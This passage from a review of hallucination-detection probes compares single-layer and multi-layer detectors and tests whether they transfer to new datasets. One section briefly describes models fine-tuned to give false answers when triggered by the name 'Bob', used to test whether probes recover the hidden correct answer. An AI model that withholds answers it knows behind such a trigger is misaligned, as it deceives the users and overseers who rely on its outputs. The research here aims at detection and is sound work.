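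The same study compares the full detector with a linear probe on a single layer, with the layer chosen on validation data. When both were trained and tested on the same benchmark, the full detector beat the probe on all six benchmarks, by nearly 6 points on average. That lead is much larger than LayerMix's, but the detector is also non-linear, reads many tokens and is far more complex than the probe. A fairer baseline would be the same detector reading only one layer.

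Combining different kinds of evidence might seem more promising than combining layers. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) combined the hidden states from a single layer of Qwen3.5-9B with output probabilities, attention patterns, and measures of what each block adds to the residual stream. They found that detectors using each of these weaker sources correctly judged a third to a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector got wrong, and they take this as evidence that the sources complement each other.

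Random guessing would get about half of those answers right, so the gain in AUROC is a better measure than that count. On the type of questions used for training, the full combination raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.839 when the model answered from memory, and from 0.929 to 0.932 when it also received a relevant passage. Even quite different kinds of evidence therefore added only slightly more on these questions than LayerMix's extra layers did. Liu and colleagues report larger gains, of 0.016 to 0.021, on some unfamiliar datasets.

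### Does combining help mainly when each readout is weak?

HalluTracer's average gain of 2.2 points is about ten times that of LayerMix, possibly because HalluTracer reads only one attention head per layer. Averaging heads over many layers may just rebuild a sum that the residual stream already contains.

Most of the results on combining layers fit this explanation. Combining layers helped the ICR Probe, which reduces each layer to one number, far more than it helped Sharma and colleagues' method, which reads full hidden states. The large lead Badu found for combining layers is an exception, but it came from one small test with a weak baseline.

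Probe accuracy does not fully explain the gap between HalluTracer and LayerMix. In Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest model that Lee and colleagues tested, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.865 on TruthfulQA, close to the 0.844 that HalluTracer's selected layers averaged on HELM. LayerMix added 0.002 to the first figure, while the depth mean added 0.040 to the second, so a small model's low accuracy does not by itself mean that other layers will help.

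HalluTracer's results also show that weak readouts alone don't guarantee a large gain from averaging. Its selected layers had a lower SNR on HaluEval2 than on HELM (1.28 compared with 1.44), yet averaging raised the SNR by only 9% on HaluEval2 and by 19% on HELM. The gain seems to depend at least as much on how evenly matched the layers are as on how weak they are.

A direct test would compare one layer with all layers on the same texts, once using attention heads and once using full hidden states (the residual stream). Guo and colleagues' appendix gives the depth mean for probes on hidden states, but no score for a single layer's hidden state. Using hidden states instead of heads raised the depth mean by about two points on HELM, so the heads lacked some information there. A single good hidden state might already contain much of what averaging recovered, or it might fall short of the average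 by as much as a single head did.

The remaining evidence comes from comparing studies that used different texts, penalties and ways of choosing the single layer. Lee and colleagues chose their layer in hindsight, which makes the single layer look better than it should, while Guo and colleagues chose theirs on the training data. This difference in method may explain some of the difference between their gains from combining layers. The explanation based on weak readouts is plausible but untested.

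Averaging all layers can be useful even when it doesn't beat the best layer, because it doesn't require choosing one. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the average scored 0.026 higher than a randomly chosen layer, but only 0.003 higher than the middle layer.

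## Whether the choice of layer holds up on new data

Most of the scores so far come from probes that researchers trained and tested on the same dataset. In practice, a probe has to classify text that its developers never labelled. This works only if the chosen layer is still a good one to read and the weights the probe learned there still separate true statements from false ones. A developer who can label new examples needs only the choice of layer to hold up, because retraining a linear probe takes seconds.

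### Why a winning layer can lose elsewhere

A probe can learn any feature that separates the two labels in its training data, including the habits of the writers of the false items. Some false sentences in the True-False dataset contain an absurd value, so a layer that clearly represents odd wording can score well there even if it represents truth poorly.

Suppose layer A has two independent readings with equal noise. One responds to odd wording with an SNR of 2, and the other responds to truth with an SNR of 1. Layer B has only a truth reading, with an SNR of 1.5. The best probe at layer A gives the wording reading twice as much weight as the truth reading, which produces an SNR of √(2² + 1²), or 2.24, and an AUROC of 0.94. The probe at layer B has an AUROC of 0.86.

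On a new dataset whose false sentences sound as natural as its true ones, the wording reading would be pure noise, but the probe at layer A would still give it twice the weight. The probe's SNR would fall to 1/√5, or 0.45, and its AUROC to 0.62, while layer B would still score 0.86. A layer sweep on the original dataset would have picked layer A, which transfers worse.

Even without such a shortcut, the direction that separates true from false may differ between datasets. If the noise is equal in all directions, a probe picks up only the part of the new gap that lies along its own direction:

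SNR on the new data = SNR along the best direction × cosine of the angle between the two directions

If the SNR along the best direction is 1.5, a direction with a cosine of 0.85 to it has an SNR of 1.28 and an AUROC of 0.82. At a cosine of 0.12, the SNR drops to 0.18 and the AUROC to 0.55, barely better than guessing.

### The layer carries over better than the direction

Lee and colleagues trained new probes on each of their three datasets of paired texts. For a given model, the best layer was nearly the same on all three.

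| Model (number of layers) | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Neighbouring layers score almost the same, so reusing a layer found on one of these datasets would lower the score very little on the others. This stability may not hold in general. In the HalluTracer study, which read single attention heads, the selected layer for Llama-3.1-8B varied far more between datasets.

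The directions carried over much less well. For each dataset, Lee and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the true texts from that of the false ones. The absolute cosine between the resulting directions averaged 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees) over all pairs of datasets and models, and the highest was 0.154. Random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would average about 0.013, so the datasets' directions have a little in common. In Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 was best on all three datasets, yet this model had the lowest average cosine, 0.10.

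These cosines don't predict exactly how a trained probe would transfer, because a probe uses more than the difference between averages. Reading along that difference alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834 on familiar data, compared with 0.952 for the regularised logistic regression. Across the six transfers between the three datasets, the AUROC on the new dataset rose with the cosine, with a correlation of 0.86. But each pair of datasets has the same cosine in both directions, so this correlation is based on only three cosine values.

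Lee and colleagues think the directions differ because the datasets contain different kinds of error. To test this, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found an average cosine of 0.85 between the directions from the two halves. They take this as evidence that the differences between datasets aren't an artefact of how each one was made. But the test doesn't separate the two explanations very well, because both halves come from the same source and share its style. A direction that reflected only TruthfulQA's way of writing false answers would also have been similar in both.

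A modest number of new labels helped, but not enough to match probes trained fully on the new data. Lee and colleagues took Mistral-7B probes trained on one dataset and adapted them with 500 examples from another. The adapted probes scored between 0.64 and 0.75, averaging 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on the target dataset. They describe this as a rapid recovery, but the average is just under halfway from chance to the fully trained score.

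### A single layer that transferred well

Bhatnagar and colleagues got much better results with DRIFT. They trained detectors on each of their four question-answering datasets and tested them on the others. Here they always read layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a relative depth of 0.68, because if they had chosen the layer using the test dataset, they would no longer have been testing on new data.

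Most AUROCs on unfamiliar datasets were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used the answer. When detectors were trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, with the best layer for each, the ranges were 0.82 to 0.87 and 0.87 to 0.94. Some transfers therefore lowered the AUROC by about 0.10, but the detectors remained useful.

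The datasets may explain part of the contrast with the nearly orthogonal directions. Bhatnagar and colleagues used only factual questions that the model answered from memory, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers. They say their method detects uncertainty, not mistakes the model learned from incorrect training data, and an uncertainty detector can work on any set of factual questions. The datasets that Lee and colleagues compared mix common misconceptions with faulty dialogue replies, which may not share a single notion of "error".

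Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained a detector on all four datasets together. It did well on each, which they took as a sign that it had learned features independent of any dataset. But they tested it only on datasets included in its training data, and a probe can do reasonably well on those even if they have nothing in common. Suppose three datasets have error directions at right angles to each other. A probe along the sum of the three directions has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each of them, so an SNR of 1.5 falls only to 0.87 and the AUROC is 0.73. On a fourth dataset whose error direction is at right angles to the other three, the same probe would do no better than chance.

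The transfer results show that one intermediate layer can hold up well on similar questions. Bhatnagar and colleagues ran the experiment only at layer 19, so the results can't be used to rank the layers. They chose layer 19 knowing that their sweep on WebQuestions, one of the four datasets, had peaked near layer 20.

### From ready-made texts to the model's own answers

Paired examples are convenient because nobody has to label what the model writes. To test whether results from paired examples carry over to generated text, Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. The model answered 817 questions, 447 of them correctly. The researchers then scored the hidden states of these answers along the direction they had found with paired examples.

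The AUROC was 0.477. With this many answers, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. The cosine between the paired direction and the direction for generated answers was −0.095.

Lee and colleagues compare the 0.477 with the 0.943 that their best probe reached on paired texts, which exaggerates the fall. They transferred only the difference between averages, a direction that scores 0.815 on paired texts in the base version of the same model. A fall from about 0.8 to chance is still a complete failure, given that the model and the set of questions stayed the same and only the source of the answers changed.

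This weakens any layer ranking from paired examples, including the middle layer's lead over the last one and the near-tie between LayerMix and the best single layer. Such a ranking shows where a model separates texts that someone else wrote. It may still hold for generated answers, since a direction can change while the best layer stays the same, as happened across datasets in Qwen2.5-7B. The pilot compared directions and did not rank layers. In the earlier comparisons, the best layer differed between ready-made and generated text in OPT-6.7b but hardly changed in Llama-2-7B. A developer who wants to check a model's own answers should therefore run the layer sweep on such answers.

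### What is true and what the model will say

On well-known facts, a model would usually give the true answer, so a probe that has learned to detect what the model would assert scores as well as one that has learned to detect what is true. Their outputs differ when the model answers wrongly despite having the correct information, but an ordinary test set contains too few clear cases of this to tell which of the two a probe has learned to detect.

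The choice of layer could matter a great deal on new data. A probe at the final layer can easily learn to detect what the model is about to output. An earlier layer may represent the correct answer before later layers replace it.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Belrose and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes on prompts where a model answered truthfully and tested them on prompts where it did not. Linear probes usually still tracked the correct answer instead of the model's output, especially at the middle layers.

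This result supports reading an intermediate layer when the output itself may be false. The experiment is a favourable case, however, because the researchers had trained the models to compute the right answer in one context and withhold it in another. If a model has instead learned a false answer, no layer contains the correct one for a probe to find.

### Reworded statements

A probe can fail on new text because its weights no longer fit, or because the model itself no longer separates true statements from false ones there. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* isolates the second cause by training and testing every probe on the altered text, so a low score can't come from weights learned on the original wording.

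The study used ten models from four families and statements from True-False, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. It altered the statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, putting them in the word order of the film character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. It used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered statements were to each model. It had first checked with the OLMo models, whose training data is public, that perplexity tracks how often similar word sequences occur in training.

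On the original True-False statements, a linear probe, a small neural network and directly asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all had an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three scored lower as the statements became less familiar, and the score from asking the model fell the most. The neural network's score also fell on the other datasets, most steeply on MMLU. Among the models, the decline was steepest in Llama-3.1-70B and almost absent in Gemma-3-4B, so greater size did not prevent it.

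Translation and negation broke the pattern. Translation sharply lowered AUROC without making the statements measurably less familiar, while negation affected neither AUROC nor familiarity. Other researchers had found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail on negated versions of their training statements. Since a newly trained neural network probe does well on such statements, the activations must still contain the information, and the earlier failure came from the old probes' weights.

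Probes were not much more robust to unfamiliar wording when the model knew the answer. On the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test, probes scored higher than on the full set, but their AUROC fell about as steeply when the wording was unfamiliar.

For each combination of model and probe, the researchers report only the best of the few layers they tested by six-fold cross-validation. If they chose that layer once and kept it for every version of the text, some of the decline might come from using a layer that doesn't suit the reworded statements. If they chose again for each version, the decline affects all the layers they tested. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the changes are artificial; few users, for example, write with random punctuation.

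### Do combined layers transfer better?

A detector that reads all layers might depend less on any one dataset's shortcuts, because it doesn't commit to a single layer. Suresh and colleagues tested this with CLAP, their method that applies attention across layers. They used TriviaQA, Natural Questions, and three sets of questions built from Wikidata about which country a city is in, when a player was born, and who appeared in a film. Training on each of the five datasets and testing on the other four gives 20 combinations.

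They compared CLAP with logistic regressions trained separately at every layer, and used these probes in four ways:

- **Last layer.** Only the probe on the final hidden state counts.
- **Most accurate layer.** The researchers keep the probe that did best on validation examples from the training dataset.
- **Most confident layer.** For each new answer, the probe with the least uncertain prediction decides.
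- **Majority vote.** Every layer's probe casts one vote.

They also included semantic entropy probes. The table gives CLAP's average gain in AUROC over each alternative, in per cent.

| Alternative | Llama-7B | Alpaca-7B | Vicuna-7B | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4.9 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Most accurate layer | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.6 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
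| Most confident layer | 4.9 | 1.1 | −1.8 | 1.4 | −2.2 | 0.7 |
| Majority vote | 1.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 45.2 | 18.0 | 35.6 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 27.8 |

These gains must be relative. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, so a gain of 45 points over a detector that guesses would put CLAP at 0.95, far above its published scores on new data. At an AUROC of 0.60, a relative gain of 1.4% is less than one point.

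CLAP beat the last layer in all five models. It also beat the most accurate layer, which is the fairer comparison, in four models, but lost to it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the newest. Using the most confident layer's prediction came even closer to CLAP and beat it in two models. Leads this small are uncertain because the table has no margins of error and the 20 combinations reuse the same five datasets.

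In relative terms, the same figures put the layer chosen on the training dataset roughly 3 to 4% ahead of the last layer on new datasets in four of the five models. Majority voting, which also combines all layers, did clearly worse than the chosen layer in Vicuna-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perhaps partly because a vote ignores each probe's confidence.

Suresh and colleagues give absolute scores for only a few transfers. In Llama-7B, the CLAP detectors trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions scored 0.574 and 0.558 on the city questions, compared with more than 0.80 on familiar data. Plain concatenation with similar compute scored 0.568 and 0.544. Suresh and colleagues call CLAP's advantage significant, but it is smaller than the variation between training runs, and none of these detectors would be much use in practice.

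The result for Gemma-2B is far better. After training on TriviaQA, CLAP scored 0.790 on the city questions, compared with 0.723 for the best single probe and 0.664 for a classifier that combined all the probes. Scores varied by about 0.04 to 0.05 between runs. The single probe is easier to compare with the classifier than with CLAP, because the probe and the classifier read the same 20 tokens of each answer. These two scored almost the same on TriviaQA, but the classifier fell six points behind on the city questions, perhaps because its layer weights overfit TriviaQA.

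Preiß's detectors did not generalise between TruthfulQA, HaluEval and ReFact, a benchmark of fairly long texts with false facts hidden in them. He had hoped that learning how much weight to give each layer would make the detectors transfer better.

He tried two remedies, training on a second benchmark after the first and freezing the learned layer weights while the rest of the detector adapted to the second benchmark. Freezing directly tests whether a weighting of layers carries over. Neither helped consistently, but in some cases each gave the best score he measured on one benchmark and reduced the loss on another, so a good weighting may sometimes be reusable.

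These experiments do not establish that combining layers improves transfer. CLAP's results are some evidence that it does, but its average lead over a well-chosen single layer is tiny, and simpler combinations did worse than that layer in several tests. The evidence for a gain on familiar data is firmer, although LayerMix beats the best layer by only 0.002. Lee and colleagues report adaptation results only for a single-layer probe, so we don't know whether LayerMix would do better on a new dataset. A decisive test would train CLAP, LayerMix, a middle-layer probe and a version of CLAP restricted to one layer on the same answers, then score all four on several unseen datasets without further adjustment.
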